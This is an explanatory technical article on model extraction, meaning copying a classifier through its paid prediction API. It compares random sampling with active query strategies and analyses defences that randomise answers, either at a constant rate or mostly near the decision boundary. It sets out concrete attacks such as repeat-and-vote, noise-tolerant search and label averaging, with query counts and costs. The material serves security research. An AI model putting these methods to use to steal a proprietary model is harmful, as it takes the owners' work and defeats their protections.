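# Random samples versus chosen queries in model extraction, and what randomised answers change

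## Copying a model through its answers: random samples, chosen queries and randomised outputs

Model extraction means training a copy of a machine-learning model from the answers its query interface returns. The interface usually belongs to a cloud service, where a company keeps a trained classifier on its own servers and charges customers for each prediction. Customers never see the model, but each input and its answer form a labelled example, so anyone who buys enough predictions can try to train a rival on them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, list the number of queries among the copier's main constraints, because services charge for queries and cap their rate.

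How many answers a copier needs depends on how the copier picks the inputs. In passive learning, the copier submits random inputs without regard to the replies, whereas in active learning the copier uses each reply to choose the next query that will best narrow down the possible models. Active learning usually needs far fewer queries. The comparison changes when a server deliberately returns wrong answers. One such defence stopped the leading active learning algorithms but failed against plain averaging over random samples.

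### The extraction experiment

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, define extraction as an experiment. A server holds a secret model. The copier knows the model's class (all linear classifiers on 64 features, say) but not which member it is. The copier sends up to q inputs, one at a time, receives the model's answer to each, and then produces a candidate copy. An error function, fixed in advance, measures how far the copy is from the original, and the attempt succeeds if the error is at most a threshold ε. A method is an extraction attack of complexity q and confidence γ if it succeeds with probability at least γ, whichever member of the class the server holds.

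Linear regression is the easy case. A model with d features has d + 1 unknown coefficients, and each numerical answer gives one linear equation in them. After d + 1 suitably independent inputs, the copier can solve the system and recover the model exactly, with zero error and confidence 1. Choosing the inputs gives no advantage, because d + 1 random points from any smooth distribution will almost surely be independent too. Choice starts to matter when the server returns only a class label, because a yes or no carries much less information than a number.

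The definition does not specify how the copier picks each input, so q can be used to compare learners that draw inputs at random with learners that calculate them.

### Same parameters, same answers, same accuracy

The error function encodes the copier's goal. The strictest goal is to recover the same parameters. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains why this is impossible for common neural networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying all the weights and the bias going into one unit by a positive number, and dividing the weights coming out of it by the same number, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so no sequence of queries can distinguish the rescaled network from the original.

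Matching the original's answers is a more sensible target. Jagielski and colleagues call a copy functionally equivalent if it agrees with the original on every possible input, and use "fidelity" for agreement on inputs from a stated distribution. Fidelity is measured by agreement, the share of test inputs on which the two models give the same answer. High fidelity can be hard to achieve even with a lot of inside knowledge. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copier had all the training data and the training settings, and the best copy reached 93.4% agreement.

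Matching the original's accuracy is a weaker goal than matching its answers, because the copy can be wrong on different inputs. If a two-way classifier and its copy are each right on 90% of inputs and their mistakes never coincide, they disagree on 20% of inputs. This doesn't matter to a thief who only wants free predictions, but it does to someone who wants to use the copy to find inputs that fool the original, because that person needs the copy to reproduce the original's mistakes too.

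### Who picks the inputs

In passive learning, the learner receives labelled inputs drawn from a distribution and has no say in which ones. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, divides active learning into three settings. With a pool, the learner ranks a large set of unlabelled inputs and requests a label for the most informative one. With a stream, inputs arrive one at a time and the learner decides immediately whether to request a label. In query synthesis, the learner may create any input, even one unlike real data.

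Settles illustrates the gain from choosing which points to label with 400 points from two overlapping clusters. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen points got 70% of the remaining points right, and one trained on 30 points chosen because the model was uncertain about them got 90%. Most of the random points were far from the decision boundary (the set of inputs where the answer changes), where labels gave the model little information. The gap was smaller on a real task, sorting messages about baseball from messages about hockey, where 30 labels gave 73% accuracy with random choice and 81% with uncertainty-based choice.

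Query synthesis, in which the learner invents its own inputs, can fail with human labellers. Settles recounts an experiment on handwritten characters in which the invented images were hybrids that no person could name. A prediction server avoids this problem because it returns a label for any well-formed input. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore take query synthesis as the right model of a copier, who needs no knowledge of the real data. They also observe that any query-synthesis learner is an extraction attack with the same query count, so results from learning theory carry over directly. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) point out in *Agnostic Active Learning* that a learner free to invent inputs can quickly find a flat boundary in a high-dimensional space, while a learner confined to real data cannot if the data contain nothing close to the boundary.

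"Passive" needs more care, because it can describe three rather different copiers:

- A copier may generate inputs with a random procedure, for instance by drawing directions evenly from a sphere. The passive algorithm of Chandrasekaran and colleagues works this way. The copier still chooses the distribution, and the inputs need not look like anything a customer would send.
- A copier may submit natural data. Jagielski and colleagues consider one who takes images from a public collection of 1.3 million and has them labelled by a model trained on a billion private images. The copy then learns the original's behaviour on images of that kind, with no guarantee elsewhere.
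- A copier may send no queries and only obtain input-answer pairs that other people's use produced, such as bought conversation logs. The extraction experiment does not cover this person, since it gives the copier access to the server.

In all three cases, no input depends on an earlier answer. The theory of passive learning requires this, and it also requires independent draws from a fixed distribution, which bought logs may not provide. For a company watching its traffic, copying is much easier to detect in some cases than in others. Random directions look strange in a query log, natural images look like ordinary customers' queries, and someone who buys another person's logs sends no queries to inspect. A copier who submits natural images but chooses each one based on earlier answers is doing pool-based active learning.

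### Finding a threshold on a line

The difference between random samples and chosen queries is easiest to see with a single feature. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model answers −1 below some threshold and +1 from the threshold upwards. A passive copier collects random points and learns that the threshold lies between the largest point labelled −1 and the smallest labelled +1.

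If the copier puts the copy's threshold at the lowest point labelled +1, the copy will be wrong on more than a share ε of inputs only if no sample landed in the stretch of length ε just above the true threshold. Mohri, in *Advanced Machine Learning*, explains the number of random samples needed in the same way, since at least one point has to fall that close to the threshold. A single draw misses the stretch with probability 1 − ε, so m draws all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, or roughly e^(−εm). For an error of at most 0.001 with 95% probability, the copier needs about 3,000 samples.

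Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, starts from the same random points but leaves them unlabelled. The learner puts them in order, asks for the label of the middle one, discards the half that can no longer contain the change, and repeats. Twelve labels are enough to find the change among 3,000 points, and the resulting copy is as good as the one that took 3,000 labels. To reach error ε, the passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels, while binary search needs on the order of log(1/ε). To cut the error tenfold, the passive learner needs ten times as many queries and the active learner needs three or four more. At the Amazon price that Chandrasekaran and colleagues list, $0.0001 a prediction, 3,000 labels cost 30 cents and twelve cost about a tenth of a cent, both too little to deter anyone.

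### From a line to a halfspace

A halfspace extends the same idea to d features. The boundary is flat, with a unit vector w (the normal) at right angles to it, and the model answers +1 to inputs on the side w points to and −1 to inputs on the other. When the boundary passes through the origin and inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, Dasgupta gives the usual requirement for passive learning as at least on the order of d/ε labels. For active learners, about d log(1/ε) labels are enough, up to smaller logarithmic factors. With 64 features and an error of 0.001, these formulas give 64,000 labels for passive learning and roughly 640 for active learning, ignoring constant factors.

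Query synthesis needs the same order of answers. *Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (2020) describes an algorithm that needs on the order of d(log d + log(1/ε)) answers. Its guarantee holds with certainty, whereas earlier guarantees held only with high probability. No method can do much better, because there are roughly (1/ε)^d directions to tell apart at precision ε. Since q binary answers can separate at most 2^q of them, q must be at least about d log(1/ε).

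Choosing queries does not always reduce the number a copier needs. In Dasgupta's example, the inputs lie on a circle and the boundary need not pass through the origin. The model might answer +1 everywhere, or everywhere except on one short arc that holds a share ε of the inputs. About 1/ε such arcs fit round the circle without overlapping, and each query tests only the arc it lands in, so the copier has to try them roughly one by one and gains nothing by choosing its queries. *Active Learning of Halfspaces under a Margin Assumption* (2011) shows that, in three or more dimensions, some input distributions remove the saving even when the boundary passes through the origin.

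A copier who can invent inputs can get around the difficulty in Dasgupta's example. Dasgupta also lifts the circle into three dimensions and adds a few points from a second circle, placed so that each of the troublesome boundaries cuts it in half. Binary search on the second circle then leads to the hidden arc. A query-synthesis learner can create the points it needs for this search, while a learner with a pool has to wait for those rare points to turn up, possibly for a very long time.

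### Geometric error and agreement

In the counts above, ε measures error as a share of inputs. Query-synthesis learners have no input distribution over which to measure that share, so work on halfspaces often uses geometric error instead. This is the distance ‖w* − w‖ between the unit normal w* of the true halfspace and the unit normal w of the copy. Experiments report this distance, which is easy to misread.

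Two unit vectors at an angle θ lie 2 sin(θ/2) apart, which for small angles is almost exactly θ in radians. The copy and the original disagree on the inputs that lie between their boundaries. Those inputs fill two opposite wedges, each of angle θ, out of a full turn of 2π. If inputs spread evenly over all directions, the two models therefore disagree on a fraction 2θ/2π, or θ/π, of them.

A geometric error of 0.1 thus means that the copy disagrees with the original on about 3% of inputs. An error of 0.0001 means that they disagree on about 3 inputs in 100,000. An error of 1.41 puts the normals at right angles, so the copy agrees with the original on only about half of inputs, no better than random guessing.

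Real inputs are not spread evenly, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues concede that geometric error often has no direct correlation with error on real data. A copy with a geometric error of 0.1 could match the original on every customer's input if none falls in the wedges where the two models disagree, or be wrong on far more than 3% of inputs if many do.

### Answers that are wrong on purpose

All the counts so far assume that the server always returns its model's answer. Under output randomisation, the operator has the server sometimes return a different answer, with a flip probability ρ for each input. Constant flipping uses the same ρ everywhere, so it affects honest customers on easy inputs as often as on hard ones. At ρ = 0.1, one answer in ten differs from the model's, and at ρ = 0.5 a binary answer is useless. Input-dependent randomisation varies ρ and adds the most noise near the decision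 boundary. In a design by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues test, the server keeps a bell-shaped distribution over similar halfspaces and draws a new one to answer each query. Nearly all the draws agree on inputs far from the boundary, but they split on inputs close to it, where the answer approaches a coin toss. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reported no notable loss of accuracy overall, so the noise mainly affects customers with borderline inputs, who may get different answers to the same query.

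Noise of either kind makes both learners' work harder, but in different ways. Balcan and colleagues describe most active strategies as "noise seeking", because the most informative inputs tend to have the least reliable labels. A single wrong answer can also mislead a binary search. If the true threshold is 0.3 and the server flips its first answer, at 0.5, the search moves into the upper half. It then ends at 0.5 even though every later answer is truthful, and the copy is wrong on a fifth of all inputs. One flipped label among 3,000 random ones would shift the best-fitting threshold by only one or two sample points. However, the active copier in that example needed 12 answers where the passive one needed 3,000, so it could ask every question 250 times with the same number of queries. Repetition helps if the truthful answer is the more frequent one, but helps very little if the answer is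 close to a coin toss.

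## Theory: servers that flip answers at a constant rate

Chandrasekaran and colleagues calculate how often a copier has to repeat each question to undo constant flipping. Their result, Proposition 1, holds for any class of models and any query-synthesis learner. Suppose the learner needs q truthful answers to reach error ε and fails with probability at most δ. Suppose also that the server's flip probability never exceeds ρ for any input, and that ρ is below 1/2. Then a copier can reach the same error from the noisy server, failing with probability at most 2δ, after this many queries:

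8/(1 − 2ρ)² × q × ln(q/δ)

### Repeating each query and taking the majority

In the attack described in the proof, the copier runs the noise-free learner to get its first input, sends that input to the server r times, and gives the learner the most frequent answer. The learner then produces its next input, and the copier repeats the procedure until the learner has its q answers.

A vote goes wrong only if at most half of the r answers are truthful. On average, a share 1 − ρ of them are truthful, which is more than half, so by a Chernoff bound the probability of a wrong vote is at most e^(−r(1/2 − ρ)²/2). The learner needs all q votes to be right, and by the union bound the probability that at least one is wrong is at most q times this bound. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for r gives 8/(1 − 2ρ)² × ln(q/δ) repeats per query. The second δ in the failure probability covers the learner's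 own chance of failing on truthful answers.

Suppose a copier's learner needs 900 truthful answers, roughly the number Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured for 64 features, and δ = 0.01. At ρ = 0.4, the first factor is 8/0.04 = 200 and the logarithm is 11.4, so the copier repeats each query about 2,280 times and sends about 2 million queries. The table gives the same calculation for other flip probabilities, with costs at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction. Its last column shows how often an honest customer gets a right answer if the model is right on 95% of inputs.

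| Flip probability ρ | Repeats per query | Total queries | Copier's bill | Right answers for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 143 | 128,000 | $13 | 86% |
| 0.2 | 254 | 228,000 | $23 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 570 | 513,000 | $51 | 68% |
| 0.4 | 2,280 | 2.05 million | $205 | 59% |
| 0.45 | 9,130 | 8.2 million | $821 | 55% |

An operator who raises the flip rate ruins the service long before the number of queries required deters a copier, although 2 million queries are easier to notice than 900. The 2 million figure is also an overestimate. Chen, Hassani and Karbasi (2016), in *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting*, analyse the same voting scheme with a tighter inequality and show that a quarter as many repeats are enough. At ρ = 0.4, that is 570 repeats per query, or about 513,000 queries in total.

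With more than two classes, the most frequent answer can be right even when most of the server's answers are wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note this for a server that chooses each wrong answer uniformly at random from the other classes. With k classes, the server returns the true class with probability 1 − ρ and each of the others with probability ρ/(k − 1), so the true class is the most likely answer as long as ρ is below (k − 1)/k. With ten classes, the limit is 0.9. At ρ = 0.6, the true class gets 40% of the answers and each wrong class less than 7%, so about 245 repeats per query are enough for the 900-query learner, fewer than a binary classifier needs at ρ = 0.4.

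The operator can remove this advantage by using the same wrong class every time it flips the answer to a given input. Repeated queries then return only two classes, and the limit returns to 1/2. *Preventing reverse engineering of black-box classifiers* (Eidem and Jacobson, 2018) proposes something similar, in which the service returns a "near-true" label, such as a similar class, for a small fraction of queries. That fraction is far below 1/2, so if the service decides afresh each time whether to flip the answer, a modest number of repeats will reveal the true label.

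### Searching without being sure of any answer

Majority voting is wasteful because it makes the copier nearly certain of each answer before moving on. Chen and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm that tolerates wrong answers during the search. They start with two features, where the unknown normal vector is a point on a circle. The copier keeps a probability for every direction on the circle, equal at first, and each round goes as follows:

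1. The copier picks the query for which half of the total probability lies with directions that predict +1 and half with directions that predict −1.
2. After the server answers, the copier multiplies the probability of every direction that predicted this answer by 2(1 − ρ), and that of every other direction by 2ρ.
3. After a set number of rounds, the copier returns the most probable direction.

With truthful answers the multipliers are 2 and 0, so each reply rules out half of the remaining directions and the method is ordinary binary search. At ρ = 0.4 they are 1.2 and 0.8. A wrong answer then lowers the probability of the true direction by a fifth, and later truthful answers raise it again. The version-space algorithm of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues instead discards every halfspace inconsistent with an answer. In the paper's tests, it broke down even at low noise because it discarded the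 true halfspace.

For two features, Chen and colleagues prove that their probabilistic method needs on the order of log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) queries. Voting needs on the order of log(1/ε) × (log log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)), because it makes extra queries to ensure confidence at every step of the search, while the probabilistic method adds them roughly once overall.

For d features, the algorithm solves d − 1 two-feature problems. It starts with the d coordinate axes, takes any two, and estimates the direction of the normal's projection onto the plane they span. That direction replaces the two axes, and after d − 1 such replacements the one remaining vector is the estimate of the normal. The final error can be as much as 5(d − 1) times the error of a single step, so each step has to be more precise than the final target. For 64 features and a final geometric error of 0.0001, each step has to be accurate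 to about 3 parts in 10 million. With truthful answers, this takes 24 queries per step, or 1,512 in all.

At ρ = 0.4, the constants in their theorem guarantee that roughly 75,000 queries are enough for the same task, compared with 2 million under Proposition 1. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran the algorithm, they needed about half the guaranteed number. Chen and colleagues also compared the algorithm with voting, using 1,000 features. For the same number of queries, the algorithm's geometric error was about ten times smaller than voting's at very low noise and about a thousand times smaller at ρ = 0.2.

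Any learner needs more queries when the server flips answers. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, a binary answer that is wrong 40% of the time carries at most 0.029 bits of information, so even a perfect learner needs about 34 times as many answers as it would from a server that never flips them. The algorithm assumes that the copier knows ρ, but if the server draws fresh noise for each query, the copier can estimate ρ by sending one input a few thousand times and counting the minority answers.

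### Why averaging survives constant flipping

An averaging learner multiplies each random input x by its label y, adds up the products and takes the direction of the sum as its estimate of the boundary's normal, w*. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the boundary passes through the origin. Multiplying an input labelled −1 by its label moves it to the side of the boundary that w* points to, where the inputs labelled +1 already are. If the server answers truthfully, every product yx therefore has a positive component along w*. The components perpendicular to w* are equally likely to point in opposite directions, so they cancel out on average.

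Now let the server flip each label with probability ρ. The label is y with probability 1 − ρ and −y with probability ρ, so its expected value is (1 − ρ)y − ρy = (1 − 2ρ)y. The factor 1 − 2ρ is the same for every input and comes out of the average:

expected value of (noisy label × x) = (1 − 2ρ) × expected value of (yx)

The expected average still points along w* but becomes shorter. At ρ = 0.4 it has a fifth of its former length. The random sideways scatter does not shrink, because every product is still a unit vector, so the scatter is now five times larger relative to the expected average. Scatter in an average of m samples falls as 1/√m, so reducing it by a factor of five takes 25 times as many samples.

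For large d, the part of yx that lies along w* averages about √(2/(πd)), and the sideways scatter of the mean is about 1/√m. Dividing the second by the first gives a typical geometric error:

ε ≈ √(πd/(2m)) / (1 − 2ρ)

With 64 features and truthful answers, an error of 0.1 takes about 10,000 samples. At ρ = 0.4 it takes 250,000.

The same argument applies to models other than halfspaces. Many learning algorithms, called statistical-query algorithms, use their samples only to estimate averages. *On the Hardness of PAC-learning Stabilizer States with Noise* (2021) gives the general rule that these algorithms still work when each label is flipped with a constant probability ρ below 1/2, provided that the error allowed in each average is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so ρ = 0.4 again requires 25 times as many.

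### What choosing queries still saves

Constant flipping thus stops neither kind of learner, but it multiplies the number of answers each needs by a factor that grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ρ)². The learners differ in how that number depends on ε. Averaging needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², so an error of 0.0001 takes a million times as many as an error of 0.1. At ρ = 0.4, the smaller error takes 250 billion samples, which would cost $25 million at Amazon's price. The 75,000 queries guaranteed to be enough for the noise-tolerant search would cost $7.50.

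Chandrasekaran and colleagues also quote a much lower query count for averaging under constant flipping, which grows only with log(1/ε). That count cannot apply to a plain average of m random samples, because its scatter falls no faster than 1/√m. Their own averaging algorithm needs a number of queries that grows as 1/ε².

A passive copier can do much better than averaging, however. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) studies random inputs drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, with every label flipped at the same rate. It shows that the number of samples needed is on the order of d/ε, up to logarithmic factors, where ε is how much more often the copy disagrees with the noisy labels than the original does. When the two answers are about equally common, as they are for a boundary through the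 origin, the paper's algorithm needs only about this many samples and runs in a reasonable time. If one answer is rare, the known efficient methods need more samples.

A geometric error of 0.0001 at ρ = 0.4 corresponds to an excess error of about 6 in a million, so d/ε is about 10 million for 64 features. Ignoring constant factors, the better passive method needs thousands of times fewer samples than averaging, but over a hundred times more than the noise-tolerant search. At a geometric error of 0.1, even averaging needs only 250,000 samples, so random inputs may be good enough for a copier.

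### When the server remembers its answers

Majority voting works only if the server tosses a new coin for every query. An operator can easily avoid new tosses by having the server store its first answer to each input, or calculate the coin toss from the input and a secret key. Sending an input 2,280 times would then return the same answer every time.

Learning theorists distinguished the two cases long before anyone applied the distinction to prediction services. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017), a survey, calls a teacher "persistent" if it always repeats its first answer to a query. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) credits Sakakibara with the repeat-and-vote technique for the non-persistent case. *Group-based Query Learning for rapid diagnosis in time-critical situations* (2009) describes persistent noise as the more stringent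 model, because repeating a query no longer helps. The usual formalisation, as in *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012), tosses one coin for every possible input before learning begins and keeps the results fixed.

A passive copier with continuous random inputs is unaffected by this change. Such a copier practically never draws the same input twice, so every answer depends on a coin that no earlier answer has used. The averages and sample counts are exactly the same as under fresh noise. (With a few yes-or-no features, random draws would repeat, and the repeats would add nothing.)

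Storing a coin for each exact input should also have little effect on the noise-tolerant search, an active method that recalculates its query after each answer and has no need to send exactly the same point again. Even a voting copier can get around the stored coins if the boundary passes through the origin. Doubling every feature of an input then leaves the true label unchanged, but a naive server would treat the doubled input as new and toss another coin. To prevent this, the operator has to make similar inputs share a coin, for instance by rescaling and rounding them first. A search that closes in on one stretch of the boundary would then keep reusing the same few coins, while random inputs would still be spread over many.

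Under stored noise, choosing queries may also save computing time. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) compares random samples with chosen queries for recovering hidden algebraic structure from data with fixed errors. Random samples contain enough information to solve the problem, but chosen queries make the calculation easier, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard.

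A passive copier is safe from stored noise only if the random changes to answers are unrelated to what the inputs look like. In *ADS-C*, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) fix the server's altered answer for each input because a copier could undo fresh noise by repeating queries. They accept that some customers will then always get the same wrong answer. Their server also uses the input itself to calculate which wrong class to return. In one test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the server applied its full distortion to a random tenth of the images, which lowered its own accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. A copier who asked for one label per image got a copy with 38.5% accuracy, down from 47.0% with unaltered labels. Ullah and Khojasteh conclude that the copy had learned the wrong answers as if they were part of the model, because those answers followed a pattern that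 more samples would not average away.

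## Theory: servers that randomise most near the decision boundary

If a server flips answers at the same rate for every query, a copier can remove the noise with a single correction. *Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering* (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, 2014) proposed a defence that puts most of the noise close to the decision boundary, where active learners send most of their queries.

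### A fresh halfspace for every query

The server draws its halfspaces from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far the draws spread in each direction. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the operator finds μ and Σ by solving a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can do quickly. The solution must ensure that any halfspace drawn from the distribution predicts the training data well. Each draw is a normal vector w, and the server's answer to a query x is the sign of the score ⟨w, x⟩. The server computes this score by multiplying each feature of x by the matching coordinate of w and adding up the products.

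The server has to draw a new halfspace for each query. If it drew one and kept it, all its answers would fit a single flat boundary, which a binary search would find as easily as any other.

The requirement that every draw be accurate on the training data also determines where the operator can add noise. If the training data hardly vary in some direction, the operator can let w vary a lot in that direction without changing many customers' answers. A copier who sends random directions will query these noisy directions much more often than customers do.

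### The probability of each answer

The analysis by Chandrasekaran and colleagues uses a simpler case, in which μ has length 1 and the draws spread equally in all directions, with standard deviation σ in each (Σ = σ²I). The probability of each answer then follows in two steps. The score ⟨w, x⟩ equals ⟨μ, x⟩ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ‖x‖, because x multiplies the independent errors in w's coordinates. The server answers +1 when this total is positive, so

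P(+1) = Φ(⟨μ, x⟩ / (σ‖x‖))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Statisticians call this a probit model and use it to relate yes-or-no outcomes to a weighted sum of features. Dividing by ‖x‖ means that only the direction of the input matters, so doubling every feature changes nothing. For inputs of length 1, |⟨μ, x⟩| is the distance to the boundary, and an input at distance a gets the wrong answer with probability Φ(−a/σ).

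The formula also shows that drawing a new halfspace each time is equivalent to keeping μ fixed and adding normal noise to its score. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared their defence with a fixed halfspace whose score had uniform noise between −1 and 1, and active learners made larger errors against the newly drawn halfspaces. Because a fixed halfspace with suitable noise gives exactly the same answers as the new draws, the difference must come from the size and shape of the noise rather than from changing the halfspace itself.

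With 64 features and σ = 0.125, a random input of length 1 has a typical distance of 1/√64 = 0.125 from the boundary, because its squared coordinates add up to 1. At that distance, the server gives the wrong answer with probability Φ(−1), or 16%. This falls to 2.3% at twice the distance and 0.13% at three times the distance. The average over all random inputs is about 25%, because many of them lie closer to the boundary than 0.125 and get much noisier answers.

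This σ adds a lot of noise. The errors in w along the 63 directions perpendicular to μ, each of size 0.125, combine to a length of about 1, so a typical draw is at about 45 degrees to μ. An operator could use this σ without annoying customers only if nearly all the customers' inputs were two or three times as far from the boundary as a random input.

### Why searches near the boundary fail

With σ = 0.125, an input at a distance of 0.001 from the decision boundary has a flip probability of Φ(−0.008), or 49.7%. The truthful answer is still more frequent, but only by 0.64 percentage points. At this flip probability, the repeat-and-vote bound of Proposition 1, for the same 900-query learner and δ = 0.01, gives 2.2 million repeats for this one input, which would cost about $220 at Amazon's price. The tighter inequality used by Chen and colleagues would reduce that to about 560,000 repeats. With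 the 2,280 repeats that were enough for constant flipping at ρ = 0.4, the majority vote would be wrong 38% of the time.

Close to the boundary, the gap between the two answers' probabilities is proportional to the distance a, and the number of repeats grows as the inverse square of the gap:

repeats ≈ 4π (σ/a)² ln(q/δ)

An input at distance 0.1 from the boundary needs about 275 repeats, one at 0.01 needs 22,000, and one at 0.001 needs 2.2 million. A binary search with truthful answers needs only one more query to halve its error. When the server randomises most near the boundary, each halving takes the search to an input half as far away, which needs four times as many repeats. The number of queries in the final votes therefore grows as 1/ε², and the search loses the log(1/ε) growth that made it attractive.

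Proposition 1 itself gives no guarantee against this defence. Every input off the boundary has a flip probability below 1/2, but that probability approaches 1/2 near the boundary, so no single ρ below 1/2 bounds it for all inputs.

The noise-tolerant search fails for a related reason, because it weighs every answer by one assumed flip probability. A copier who assumes ρ = 0.4 gives too little weight to answers for inputs further than 0.032 from the boundary, where the real flip probability is lower, and too much weight to answers for closer inputs, where it is higher. Near the boundary, the copier therefore becomes confident much faster than the evidence justifies, and can settle on a wrong direction. Assuming a flip probability of 0.497 would make the weight low enough at a distance of 0.001, but the search would need a huge number of rounds and would still give too much weight to answers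 at smaller distances.

Splitting the problem into pairs of features makes this worse. If the coordinates of μ are about equal in size, its projection onto the plane of the first two axes is only 0.18 long. Every query of length 1 in that plane is then within 0.18 of the boundary, so even the clearest answer is wrong 8% of the time. To reach a final geometric error of 0.0001, each step needs such precision that its last queries are extremely close to the boundary, and a reliable vote on one of them would take hundreds of trillions of repeats.

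Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimated the flip probability for the queries that this search generates and found averages between 48% and 52%. They concluded that a copier cannot know in advance which majority answers to trust. But in the probit model, the flip probability never exceeds 50% if the true halfspace is μ, the mean of the draws. The averages above 50% may be sampling error, because an estimate from 1,000 draws is typically off by 1.6 percentage points. μ may also have differed slightly from the separately trained halfspace used as the truth. In that case, the server's usual answer is wrong for inputs between the two boundaries, and repeating those queries would lead the copier to μ. A copy of μ would still match the answers that customers most often receive.

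This explains why existing searches fail when they rely on correct signs near the boundary, but it does not rule out an active learner designed for this kind of noise.

### Why averaging still works

The argument that averaging still works when the server flips answers at a constant rate relied on the factor 1 − 2ρ being the same for every input. When the server randomises most near the decision boundary, the factor depends on the input, so a different argument is needed.

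A random input x of length 1 is the sum of a part along μ, of size a = ⟨μ, x⟩, and a part z perpendicular to μ. Its mirror image has the same a but perpendicular part −z. A random draw from the sphere is equally likely to produce either input, and both have the same flip probability because it depends only on a. Their perpendicular contributions therefore cancel on average, however noisy the labels are.

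Along μ, an input contributes a × (2Φ(a/σ) − 1) on average. The two factors always have the same sign, so the contribution is never negative. The expected average must therefore point along μ.

Inputs close to the boundary get nearly random labels, but this does little damage because those inputs are almost at right angles to μ and would add little along μ even with true labels. The inputs that contribute most are far from the boundary, where the server usually returns the true label.

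For large d, the expected average has a length of about √(2/(πd)) / √(1 + dσ²), and the sideways scatter is still about 1/√m for m samples. Dividing the scatter by the length gives the typical geometric error:

ε ≈ √(πd(1 + dσ²) / (2m))

With 64 features and σ = 0.125, dσ² = 1, so the noise doubles the number of samples needed. Reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 20,000 samples, compared with 10,000 from a truthful server. The 20,000 samples cost $2. The table shows the same calculation for other values of σ and compares the results with constant flipping at the same average flip probability.

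| σ | Average flip probability on random inputs | Samples for error 0.1, noise near boundary | Samples for error 0.1, constant flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 7.8% | 10,700 | 14,100 |
| 0.0625 | 14.8% | 12,600 | 20,200 |
| 0.125 | 25% | 20,100 | 40,200 |
| 0.25 | 35% | 50,300 | 115,000 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 171,000 | 413,000 |

For the same share of wrong answers, noise concentrated near the boundary is easier to average out than noise spread evenly. The defence protects better against searches but worse against passive learners. Storing the answer to each input would not change the table either.

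Averaging is still expensive if the copier wants high precision. At σ = 0.125, reducing the error to 0.001 takes about 200 million samples, which cost $20,000.

### The published algorithm and its guarantees

Chandrasekaran and colleagues turn this into an attack, their Algorithm 1, with a check for copiers who do not know σ. The copier chooses a target error ε and a guess σ̂, which should be at least as large as σ and at least 1/√d. The attack then goes as follows:

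1. The copier calculates the number of samples m and a minimum length l from the formulas below.
2. The copier draws m inputs evenly from the sphere of radius 1 and asks the server for one label each.
3. The copier multiplies each input by its label and averages the products to get a vector v.
4. If v is at least as long as l, the copier divides v by its length and returns the result as the copy's normal vector. If v is shorter, the attempt has failed.

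The two formulas are:

m = (15π)² / ε² × d × max(1, dσ̂²) × ln(2d/δ)

l = 1 / (12dσ̂)

The length test works because noisier answers shorten the average. A short v indicates more noise than the copier allowed for, which means that m was probably too small. The appendix proves three guarantees, each of which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

- If σ is at most σ̂, the geometric error of the copy is at most ε.
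- If σ is at most σ̂, and σ̂ is at least 1/√d, then v passes the length test.
- If σ is at least 20 times σ̂, then v fails the length test.

The proof takes μ as the first coordinate axis and bounds each coordinate of v separately. By the mirror-image argument, each sideways coordinate averages to zero, and Bernstein's inequality limits its deviation from zero to about √(8 ln(2d/δ)/(md)). For the coordinate along μ, the proof uses only inputs at least 1/√d from the boundary, because the rest cannot make the average negative. The expected length along μ is therefore at least 1/(3π√d), with this bound multiplied by 1/(σ√d) if σ exceeds 1/√d. The formula for m makes the sideways coordinates small enough, relative to this length, for the angle between v and μ to meet the target.

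These bounds are very conservative. With 64 features, σ̂ = 0.125, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula requires 134 million samples, several thousand times the 20,000 that give a typical error of 0.1. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest dividing the constant (15π)² by 100 or 1,000 in practice.

However, cutting the constant weakens the length test. The guarantees do not cover a σ between one and 20 times σ̂. Suppose σ is 1.1, about nine times the guess of 0.125. The expected length of v is then about 0.011, just above the minimum of 0.0104, so v will often pass the test. The error would still be below 0.01 with all 134 million samples, but with a thousandth of them it would be about 0.24, more than twice the target, and the copier might get no warning.

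### Two slips in the description

The main text's description of the attack contains two slips that anyone implementing it has to correct. Both are also in the version Chandrasekaran and colleagues published at the USENIX Security conference.

The pseudocode defines v as the sum of the labelled inputs, while the proof uses their mean. Dividing by m does not change the direction of v, so the copy is the same either way. But the length test is useless with a sum. If the server answered every query by tossing a fair coin, the sum of 134 million random unit vectors would have a length of about 11,600, far above the 0.0104 that the test requires, so the attack would return a random direction and report success.

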